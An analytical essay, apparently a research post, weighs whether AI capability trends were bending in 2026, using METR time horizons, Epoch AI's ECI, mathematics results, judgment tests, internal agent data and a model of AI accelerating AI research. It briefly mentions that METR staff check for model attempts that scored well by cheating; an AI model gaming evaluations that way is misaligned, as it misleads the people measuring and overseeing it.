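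Applying the same correction to every forecast is much riskier. Someone who checked the 2016 survey in 2022 would have found little bias to correct, yet the researchers' next forecasts were for much slower progress than occurred. Forecasters who had just seen o3 overcorrected on FrontierMath. Ryan Greenblatt changed his forecast to slower progress after GPT-5, and over the following months that looked too cautious. There were also fewer separate surprises than the long list of underestimates suggests, because Minerva, the reasoning models and the mathematics results of 2026 each exceeded many forecasts at once.

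When nobody can say what caused an error, wider ranges are the safer response, and many people's ranges are already too narrow. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked his readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain various results in 2027 and 2030. He points out in *Forecasting AI 2025 update* that the ranges for one question about programming contests overlap so little that at most half of the readers can be right. The AI Digest forecasters did better on two benchmarks, RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, where about 87% of their 80% ranges contained the result. Only 58% of their 80% ranges for revenue did.

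Corrections also do not carry over well from one subject to another. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who foresaw AI's technical progress by trusting trend lines have a worse record on politics and the economy, where the same method often fails. Even within AI, accuracy on near-term questions has been little help in judging who is right on long-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, it barely correlated with participants' views on existential risk. Among the AI Digest forecasters, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected such machines later.

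LEAP's members have revised their long-term views cautiously. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters came to expect a somewhat larger impact from AI by 2040. But the median expert still gave 2050 as the year when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, if they ever do. That date may well be too late, but AI's early success on FrontierMath is weak evidence that it is, unless mathematics scores also track progress on the other work AGI would have to do.

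## Whether the capability trend lines are bending

The camps disagree first about whether the capability trends are bending. Most of the argument is about METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's ECI, and much of it depends on how the two organisations calculate these measures.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times (2 hours for times of 1 hour and 4 hours). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these people know little about the project beforehand. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire could finish in two hours, and someone familiar with the code might be much faster.

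METR then gives each task to an AI model six times, and software marks the results. Staff check for attempts that scored well by cheating. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, a reflects the model's ability, and b is how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = a/b. With invented values of a = 3.6 and b = 0.6, log₂(t) is 6 and the 50% time horizon is 64 minutes. At an 80% chance the left side is about 1.39, so the same model's time horizon is 13 minutes.

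METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. The slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about two hours, and the AI is usually several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task therefore adds much less information than trying a new one, and the precision of a time horizon depends mainly on how many suitable tasks METR has.

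### How the ECI combines benchmarks

A benchmark from 2023 is too easy for today's models, and GPT-4 would score close to zero on many of today's benchmarks. The ECI links old and new tests through the models that took both. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. Epoch AI described a version of the method for a mathematics index that it built on a similar scale. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

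P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − d)))

where A is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and s is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. If one model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 10% on a new one, the new one must be much harder. A later model that scores 60% on the new benchmark must then be more capable, even if nobody ran it on the old one.

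On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly two-thirds of the gap between those two models. GPT-6 Astra later reached 169, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2's November record of 174.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that each measure involves a tradeoff. The ECI can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie ability to anything outside them, but this also makes its units hard to interpret. Time horizons use a unit that is easy to understand, but they only cover tasks for which we know how long humans take.

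### How fast time horizons have grown

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025, when time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR revised its task set in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave doubling times for several periods. The figure for November 2026 comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

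| Tasks used | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 170 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Original 170 | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Revised 228 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Original 170 | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Revised 228 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 set, with much longer tasks | Leading models up to autumn 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

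On either of the first two sets of tasks, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later, as we would expect if progress had sped up at some point. Redwood Research saw the same pattern in August 2025, with time horizons doubling about every 185 days in 2024 and about every 135 days in 2025.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. Moving from the old set to the revised one shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR had changed the tasks again before the 3.6 months reported in November, so that figure does not show that progress has slowed since the 89-day estimate.

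*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, estimated growth at about ten times a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which models practise tasks and are scored) used a large share of computing budgets. Growth was still about ten times a year in November 2026, but the predicted slowdown could still come in 2027.

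### Running out of long tasks

The fitted curve is reliable only where a model fails a fair number of tasks. If the model succeeds at nearly all of them, its 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, and METR has to extend the curve past its data. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less.

The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the revised tasks gave a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% range from just under 3 hours to about 12. For Opus 4.6, less than three months later, Cotra reported a far wider range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

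METR responded with another set of tasks and published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report's full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes tasks far longer than the original ones, and some that call for judgment, on which models did worse. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

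Long tasks are expensive to time, so it matters how much the human times affect the results. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would make every time horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the time horizons by the same factor moves every point on a logarithmic chart by the same distance, so the slope stays the same.

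That protection fails if the error grows with task length. For example, METR may have hired stronger people for harder tasks, and their fast times would make those tasks seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### One speedup or several

The doubling times suggest that progress sped up, but they don't show whether it is still speeding up. Epoch AI's tests from April 2026 help answer that question. Epoch tried eight kinds of curve on each of its four measures, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the earlier models only, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another model and repeated the process.

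On the three measures that had sped up, two straight lines gave the best predictions, with the steeper one for reasoning models. That fits a single speedup followed by steady growth. But several curves that keep accelerating did almost as well, so these results cannot rule out a continuing speedup. On the fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, one straight line did best. The test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggested that developers had not trained models for such conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in speed hard to detect.

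*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of short posts, breaks the ECI trend down by company. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once. Because the record score comes from whichever company is ahead, someone who looked only at the record might count two speedups and conclude that AI now progresses four times as fast as before 2024. The cause of Anthropic's speedup is a separate dispute, over whether AI is speeding up AI research.

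The newest evidence for a further speedup comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on its own code, which the models had not seen. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

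Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, reports that two broader measures of ability, the ECI and a similar index that METR calculates, show no matching break in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggested this is because models also differ in how well they use long stretches of output, such as written reasoning, and gains of that kind raise benchmark scores even if the prediction error barely changes.

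Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the error does not depend on reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports Kaplan's observation that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased Anthropic's ECI scores but hardly changed its error. The fall in OpenAI's error is therefore a reason to watch for faster gains, but weak evidence that they have begun.

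The best ECI score grew at close to its usual pace from January to August, then rose unusually fast in the autumn, gaining 13 points in about three months. A few strong releases close together could produce such a jump, so it is too early to call it a new trend. But the jump is much harder to reconcile with a slowdown in the second half of 2026.

### The S-curve reading

Ge and colleagues made the most specific case that growth was slowing, fitting an S-curve on which the slowdown began in June 2025. With data up to November 2025, the average squared gap between curve and data was 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair because they had fitted their curve to the hours, while METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the hours. They had also scored both curves on data used to fit them.

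METR fitted an S-curve in 2025 and found a bend far in the future. We would expect estimates to disagree this much, because early data give little indication of when an S-curve will bend.

Ge's two-part model, with separate S-curves for base models and reasoning, has this formula:

time horizon = c × B × (1 + g × R)

B is the base model's ability, and R is the ability added by reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning training. The parameters c and g set their weights. In the fit, B bends in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models came out, and R bends in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Ge and colleagues also proved that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced bends can look exponential until the last bend and then stop growing.

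Both versions now look wrong, though the evidence against the single S-curve is much stronger. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its value at the bend. The two models closest to the June 2025 bend were OpenAI's o3, at 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, at 109, so the ceiling should be between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks. The revised tasks gave most recent models longer time horizons, which would raise the ceiling to about five and a half hours. A horizon of a working week, about 40 hours, is also far above that higher ceiling.

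In the two-part model, R can at most double after its bend, and B should have nearly levelled off by then, so the time horizon can do little more than double from its June 2026 level. If it had grown from five hours in November 2025 at METR's long-run pace, it would have reached about ten hours in June, and the ceiling would be about 20, well below GPT-6 Astra's 40. If it had instead doubled every four months, the June level would be about 17 hours and the ceiling about 34. Measurement error could easily account for the gap between 34 and 40.

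It is therefore harder to rule out a bend in mid-2026 from time horizons alone, and the autumn jump in the ECI is better evidence against one. The general idea could still be right even if both fits fail, because a new breakthrough would add another S-curve. Its defenders would have to define a breakthrough beforehand to make the idea testable.

### What a longer time horizon means

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Leading models passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speedup around 2024 may have come from the tasks' similar difficulty rather than from faster improvement in the models.

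It cannot explain the pace since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later. The time horizon therefore doubled 2.4 times, or about once every 3.7 months, and the whole increase lies above the flat stretch. The ranges around both time horizons are wide, but the doubling time is close to the one METR obtained with its longer tasks.

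Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours. Once rescaled, these estimates matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly. People who distrust the hours can therefore still read METR's chart as a record of rising ability on software tasks, much as they would read the ECI.

The problem could return with longer tasks. The data stop at about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in the same way beyond that. If tasks of one to four weeks turn out to be about equally hard for AI, time horizons could jump from one week to four with little real progress. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the chart could appear to show a plateau even though AI was improving at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside the time horizons, which would help readers recognise either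 case.

Lewis (2026) takes the objection further in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same change in ability, the way a degree Celsius always stands for the same change in temperature. If so, nobody can say whether ability itself is growing exponentially. People can still make and check predictions about a particular measure, such as when METR will report a time horizon of a month, and most forecasts in this dispute are of that kind.

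Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the charts with AI companies' data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is mainly a reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that AI can do in an office. If the gap stayed constant, it would be compatible with any doubling time. Naam says the gap is growing, because from June to October 2026 OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Four months of data from one company is not much evidence about a trend, but a few more years of such data would be.

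### Why one measurement could not decide

A single time horizon is little help in determining whether the trend is bending. For example, suppose the longest time horizon was five hours in November 2025. If it doubles every D months, it will be 5 × 2^(13/D) hours 13 months later.

The published S-curve fit has a ceiling below the five-hour starting point, so the table uses a higher one. In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 173 minutes, around 80–90% of the way to the published ceiling. If five hours is equally close to the table's ceiling, that ceiling is about six hours.

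| Hypothesis | Time horizon in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | About 18 hours |
| Doubling every four months | About 48 hours |
| S-curve, raised to pass through five hours | About 6 hours |

These are very different futures, but all three figures fall within METR's range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That range covers 3.6 doublings, and 18 and 48 hours are only 1.4 doublings apart.

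If we assume that measurement errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with a 95% range as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, a reading of exactly 48 hours would be only roughly three times as probable under four-month doubling as under seven-month doubling. Someone who started at even odds should move to about 75% for four-month doubling. The same reading would count against the S-curve by a factor of well over 100. With the narrower range that METR gave for Opus 4.5, the Bayes factor between the two doubling times would rise from three to about 30. Adding more long tasks would therefore help more than measuring another model on a saturated set.

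### A reading that could decide

A test of the trend over the coming year could start from GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the longest should reach about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, by 30 November 2027. If the pace falls back to one doubling every seven months, it should reach about 130 hours. If progress stops, it should still be about 40 hours.

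The halfway points between the three predictions on a logarithmic scale, 70 and 230 hours, are reasonable thresholds. A measurement above 230 hours would support the current pace, one between the thresholds would support a return to the older pace, and one below 70 hours would support a stall. METR would need to measure the 2026 and 2027 models on the same tasks, with a 95% range whose upper end is no more than about four times its lower end. A result close to one of the predictions would then be more than 100 times as likely under that prediction as under either of the others.

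METR may not be able to meet those conditions. It would need many tasks that take people several weeks or months, and reliable estimates of how long each one takes. If it can only give a wide range again, the question will still be open at the deadline, so it makes sense to choose a second indicator now.

The ECI is the obvious candidate for measuring a slowdown, but the result depends on the starting point. At 14 points a year, the record would rise from 174 in November 2026 to 188 in November 2027. Starting from January 2026, when the record was 154, the same growth would bring it to only about 180, because the autumn's gains put the record ahead of the trend. A best score of 183 in November 2027 would look like a slowdown by the first calculation and slightly faster than normal growth by the second. A score below 180 would be slow by both, so 180 is the safer threshold.

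## Whether gains carry over to judgment and everyday work

Time horizons and most of the benchmarks in the ECI cover work that software can check, so they are little evidence of whether AI is also getting better at work that needs judgment. Sceptics predicted that AI would not find anything new and that its gains would stay within checkable tasks. People often treat these as one prediction, but the mathematics of 2026 refuted the first and hardly tested the second.

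### What the mathematics showed

In September 2026 OpenAI's AI settled the Millennium Prize question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. The AI did not solve the equations themselves, as early rumours claimed. Doing so would have amounted to understanding turbulence. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out.

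Publicity favours spectacular successes, so counting solutions across a list of problems gives better evidence. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) looked at the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. AI and mathematicians had resolved 32 of them in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. As an annual rate, that is 16 times the previous record of four in a single year.

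The count includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI, and mentions in papers measure fame better than difficulty. AI companies also targeted famous problems. Lists of solved problems can also mislead by recording old solutions as new. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" on a website in the 20 months to August 2025, but people had solved some of them years before. The best-known problems in mathematics are unlikely to stay listed as open for years after being solved, and no plausible correction would reduce the count of 32 in six months to the old average of less than one a year.

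djbinder found no support for some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. A counterexample disproves a conjecture with a single case, so a fast enough search might find one without much understanding. Among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

We know much less about how often AI fails. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main results had not improved for at least a decade, and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures it tried, and said it had tried and failed to solve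 the Millennium Prize problems. That reported failure turned out to be a poor guide to what happened the following month.

If the success rate was 1–5%, each solution took 20 to 100 attempts, or roughly $40,000 to $200,000. That is cheap for a problem that had gone unsolved for a decade, as long as someone can pick out the good attempt. In mathematics, software can often do this. When OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in October, it withdrew three and revised 14 within a day, according to Grossman's *Mathslopapocalypse* (2026). A company that asked AI for 100 business plans would have to read them all, and might not learn for years which one was good.

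The proofs are weak evidence about whether gains spread beyond mathematics. People who think AI will improve only on checkable tasks and people who think the gains are general should both have expected rapid progress in mathematics, so the Bayes factor between the two views is close to 1. Anthropic's models also surprised experts by completing a very difficult calculation in quantum field theory, but that is close to being a mathematics problem too.

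The prediction about novelty can hold only in a narrower form, that AI finds new answers but not new questions. The Fields medalist Terence Tao (2026) pointed out that anyone can generate endless open problems, such as working out a very distant digit of pi, but that most of them lead nowhere. He worries that the good ones are running out. People also did a lot of preparation that is easy to overlook. Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website had to work out the most sensible version of each.

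A prediction about "new questions" needs a resolution criterion as much as one about "new discoveries" did. A reasonable criterion would be that, by the end of 2028, three research groups with no tie to an AI company have each published a paper on a conjecture that AI proposed without a human suggesting the topic. Without a criterion, sceptics could narrow the prediction each time AI met it.

### Tests of judgment

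For its November 2026 tests, METR added two tasks that software cannot mark. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

The same article says that METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are consistent only if METR still wouldn't use a borderline design. Either way, AI improved over the year at a task that depends heavily on judgment. This is weak evidence against a plateau there, because two verbal grades don't give a rate of progress. Matt Putz, a member of the METR team, expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish.

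Epoch AI has tested AI on its own work twice this year. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how an employee gave AI agents three real tasks in February and forecast when they would produce work good enough for the employee to use.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web page for a complex economic model | The page worked, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's | 10% | Late 2027 |
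| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | After two rounds of comments, it still had so many errors that starting again was easier | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | An agent copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The last task takes the employee about two hours and is mostly tedious. It was easy to check, but still not easy for AI. The article was harder to judge, but many of its faults were ordinary, such as missing graphs and omitted survey questions.

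By then, according to the same piece, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, an expensive OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. Benchmark tasks have to be tidy and self-contained so that people can rerun them on new models. An employee often has to work out what the task is, and knows things about the employer that nobody has written down. AI can therefore do very well on GDPval and still write an article that its editor would reject.

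The second trial was larger and much more recent. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks drawn from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In hand grading, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two models roughly tie on the ECI, so the index did not predict this 17-point difference in real work.

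On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. METR's philosophy task, which also required models to tell good work from bad, points to a similar weakness. That weakness could slow progress on judgment in particular. Developers can train a model on mathematics because software can mark its answers. People or AI would have to mark essays and research plans, but people are slow and expensive, and AI, on this evidence, is not yet a good enough judge.

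### Everyday tasks

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls AI "jagged" because it can match experts on hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. The paper proposes measuring this unevenness with a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses. Such profiles could help people look for a plateau, because an average score can rise while the weak spots don't improve. Weak spots matter a lot in everyday work, since an assistant that sometimes gets simple things wrong still needs supervision.

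People who use AI every day are poorly placed to tell whether it is still improving. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Fable 5.2 was not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most household purposes, and recommended Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks. Someone who only asks for recipes and polite emails might wrongly conclude that AI has stopped improving, because those requests are now too easy to show differences between models.

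Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, gave the model harder work and called it "almost" AGI, meaning almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He still found parts of many tasks where it did much worse than people. He wrote that these gaps were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or made-up facts. That will also make them harder to turn into indicators.

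### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the best data so far on how AI does at work that people actually give it. It estimates how often OpenAI's agents completed tasks from the company's researchers without further help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results for two lengths of task.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
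|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. Taken at face value, this means the length of real work tasks they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

The success rate may overstate the agents' improvement, because the mix of tasks changed. Researchers learn what agents are good at, and success would rise if they simply got better at choosing which tasks to hand over. It could also fall if better agents led people to give them harder work. Researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop".

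Results for different kinds of work only partly fit the idea that AI is good at whatever software can check. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models, even though software can test much of that code. The two kinds of task may differ in length, but the comparison suggests that checkability does not ensure success when the work is intricate and tied to a company's own systems.

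### Naam's ratios

Naam argues that such figures discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. For each company, he divides the time horizon that a chart implies by the one in the company's own data, both at an 80% success rate.

| What Naam compares with company data | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark horizon of the same model, estimated from its ECI score | 33 | 41 |
| The *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
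| Benchmark horizon of the best model on 1 September 2026, also estimated from the ECI | 133 | 177 |

Naam puts the benchmark horizon in the bottom row at 26.7 hours. Dividing that by the row's ratios gives internal time horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If he used the same internal figures throughout, the benchmark horizon in the top row would be around six and a half hours. The top row is the fairest comparison because it compares one model in two settings. The bottom row compares the best model in the world with whichever models the companies' data cover, which alone makes the ratios about four times as large.

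Naam acknowledges several objections, including that the ECI may be the wrong index because it covers much more than the software tasks in METR's tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model 170 on a mathematics version of the index and 164 on a software version. If mathematics had inflated a model's overall score by as much as six points, that would equal about five months of progress at 14 points a year. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the benchmark horizon would then be about 2.7 times too long, and Naam's 33 would drop to 12. His comparison with *AI 2027* does not depend on the ECI, though it tests a forecast rather than a measurement.

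The human times may not be comparable either. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's estimates may assume someone who knows the code and would need less time for the same job. Other errors in the times are small compared with a factor of 33. For instance, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would lengthen METR's time horizons by 28–47%, which would slightly widen Naam's gap.

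Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, but the data to check this are missing. METR looked at evidence inside the company, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam calls this irresponsible and wants Anthropic to publish as much as OpenAI has. The ratios for OpenAI and Google are so similar that Anthropic would have to be extraordinarily far ahead to be an exception to the pattern.

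So the gap is probably real, though smaller than the headline ratios. Naam's explanation, that benchmarks leave out the messiness of real work, is very plausible.

### A gap in level or a gap in growth

A gap of this kind is not in itself evidence of a plateau. Suppose that the time horizon on real work is always the benchmark horizon divided by a constant k. Both then grow at the same rate, and real work lags behind by

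lag = D × log₂(k)

where D is the doubling time. With a k of 33 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, real work is 18 months behind. With a doubling time of seven months, it is about three years behind. People planning for the effects of AI would care a lot about that delay, but it would be a delay and not a ceiling.

AI's ability to use a computer by looking at the screen seems to have followed this pattern. The Epoch AI employee who tried to automate the job noted that METR's time horizons for such tasks were 40–100 times shorter than its headline figures but grew at about the same rate, doubling roughly twice a year. At that rate, they trail the headline figures by about three years.

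A plateau in real work would mean that k keeps growing about as fast as the benchmark horizon. Naam's claim that OpenAI's internal time horizon is falling further behind the charts is of this type. If the gap kept widening for years, it would support the sceptics' second prediction.

OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. Fitting METR's formula for the chance of success to the two lengths of task, using the middle of each range, gives a 50% time horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 15 minutes in October. It doubles every five months, which is a normal rate. But the 80% time horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. This slow growth agrees with what Naam reports, and the October figure is close to his 12 minutes.

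Impossible tasks could account for much of the difference. Researchers sometimes give an agent a job that nobody could do, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If one task in five were impossible, even a perfect agent could succeed at most 80% of the time. The table shows the 80% time horizon for the remaining tasks if we assume that some share of OpenAI's tasks was impossible.

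| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |
| 40% | 34 minutes | 145 minutes | 3.4 months |

These numbers are rough because they come from extending a curve through two points to tasks much shorter than either, and from assuming that impossible tasks were equally common at both lengths and in both months. Even so, the objection weakens Naam's claim of a gap in growth much more than his claim of a gap in level. If 10% of tasks were impossible, the ratio of 33 between the levels would fall only to about 21, and it would take 40% to bring it below 4. But 20% is enough to change the growth estimate from near-stagnation to a doubling every six months.

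But the calculation works just as well if people could have done those tasks and only AI could not. In that case, the slow growth at 80% is real and comes from a block of ordinary work that better models keep failing at. OpenAI's success rates are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. Someone would have to test whether people can finish the tasks that agents failed.

### The measurement that would settle it

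METR or Epoch AI could settle most of this with a fixed set of real tasks. They would collect about 100 half-day jobs from several workplaces that only a skilled person can judge, such as planning an experiment or deciding which findings belong in a summary. An employee would do each job first to confirm that it is possible and to provide a baseline. The tasks would stay private so developers could not train on them.

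The best model of December 2026 and the best of December 2027 would then attempt the whole set. Experts would grade the models' and employees' work mixed together, with no names attached, and in one sitting so that their standards could not drift between the two years. An attempt would pass if the expert would use it without changes.

Suppose the 2026 model passes 30% of the tasks. If judgment improves as fast as checkable work, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the 2027 model should pass about 66%, assuming success falls with task length as it did in OpenAI's October figures. If judgment improves half as fast, it should pass about 48%. If only checkable work improves, it should still pass about 30%. The halfway points between these predictions, 39% and 57%, are natural thresholds for telling them apart. With 100 tasks, a result equal to one of the three predictions would be at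 least 30 times as likely under that prediction as under either of the others.

The employees' part would take about 50 working days, and the grading would take more. The total expense would be small compared with what AI companies spend on computing. OpenAI could run a rougher version almost at once. It would need to save a sample of the tasks its researchers delegated in October, with the code and files as they stood when each task was delegated, and give the same tasks to each new model.

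## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

For most of the period that METR's and Epoch AI's trend lines cover, people did nearly all the research that improved AI. If AI now does a growing share of it, progress will be faster than if those trends simply continued. Otherwise the trends may flatten, because each improvement tends to take more work to find than the last. Companies have kept up the pace by hiring more researchers and buying more chips, but they cannot keep doing so at the same rate forever.

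### The feedback loop

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, breaks the loop into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (2026):

1. Capability to research labour. Better AI does more of an AI researcher's work. This adds little if AI improves mainly at things researchers seldom need, or if people still have to do an essential part of every project.
2. Research labour to total research effort. Researchers test their ideas on chips, so extra labour achieves little if it only lengthens the queue for them. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs.
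3. Total effort to capability. More research makes AI better, but by less and less as the easy improvements run out.

A toy model shows how strong the whole loop has to be. Suppose people and new chips alone would improve AI by one unit a year, and each year's progress adds g times as much to the next year's. If g is below 1, progress levels off at

progress per year = 1 / (1 − g)

If g is 0.5, AI's rate of improvement levels off at twice what it would have been without the loop. If g is 1 or more, the rate keeps rising until something else limits it, which people call an intelligence explosion. So AI could greatly speed up its own development without setting off an explosion.

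### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

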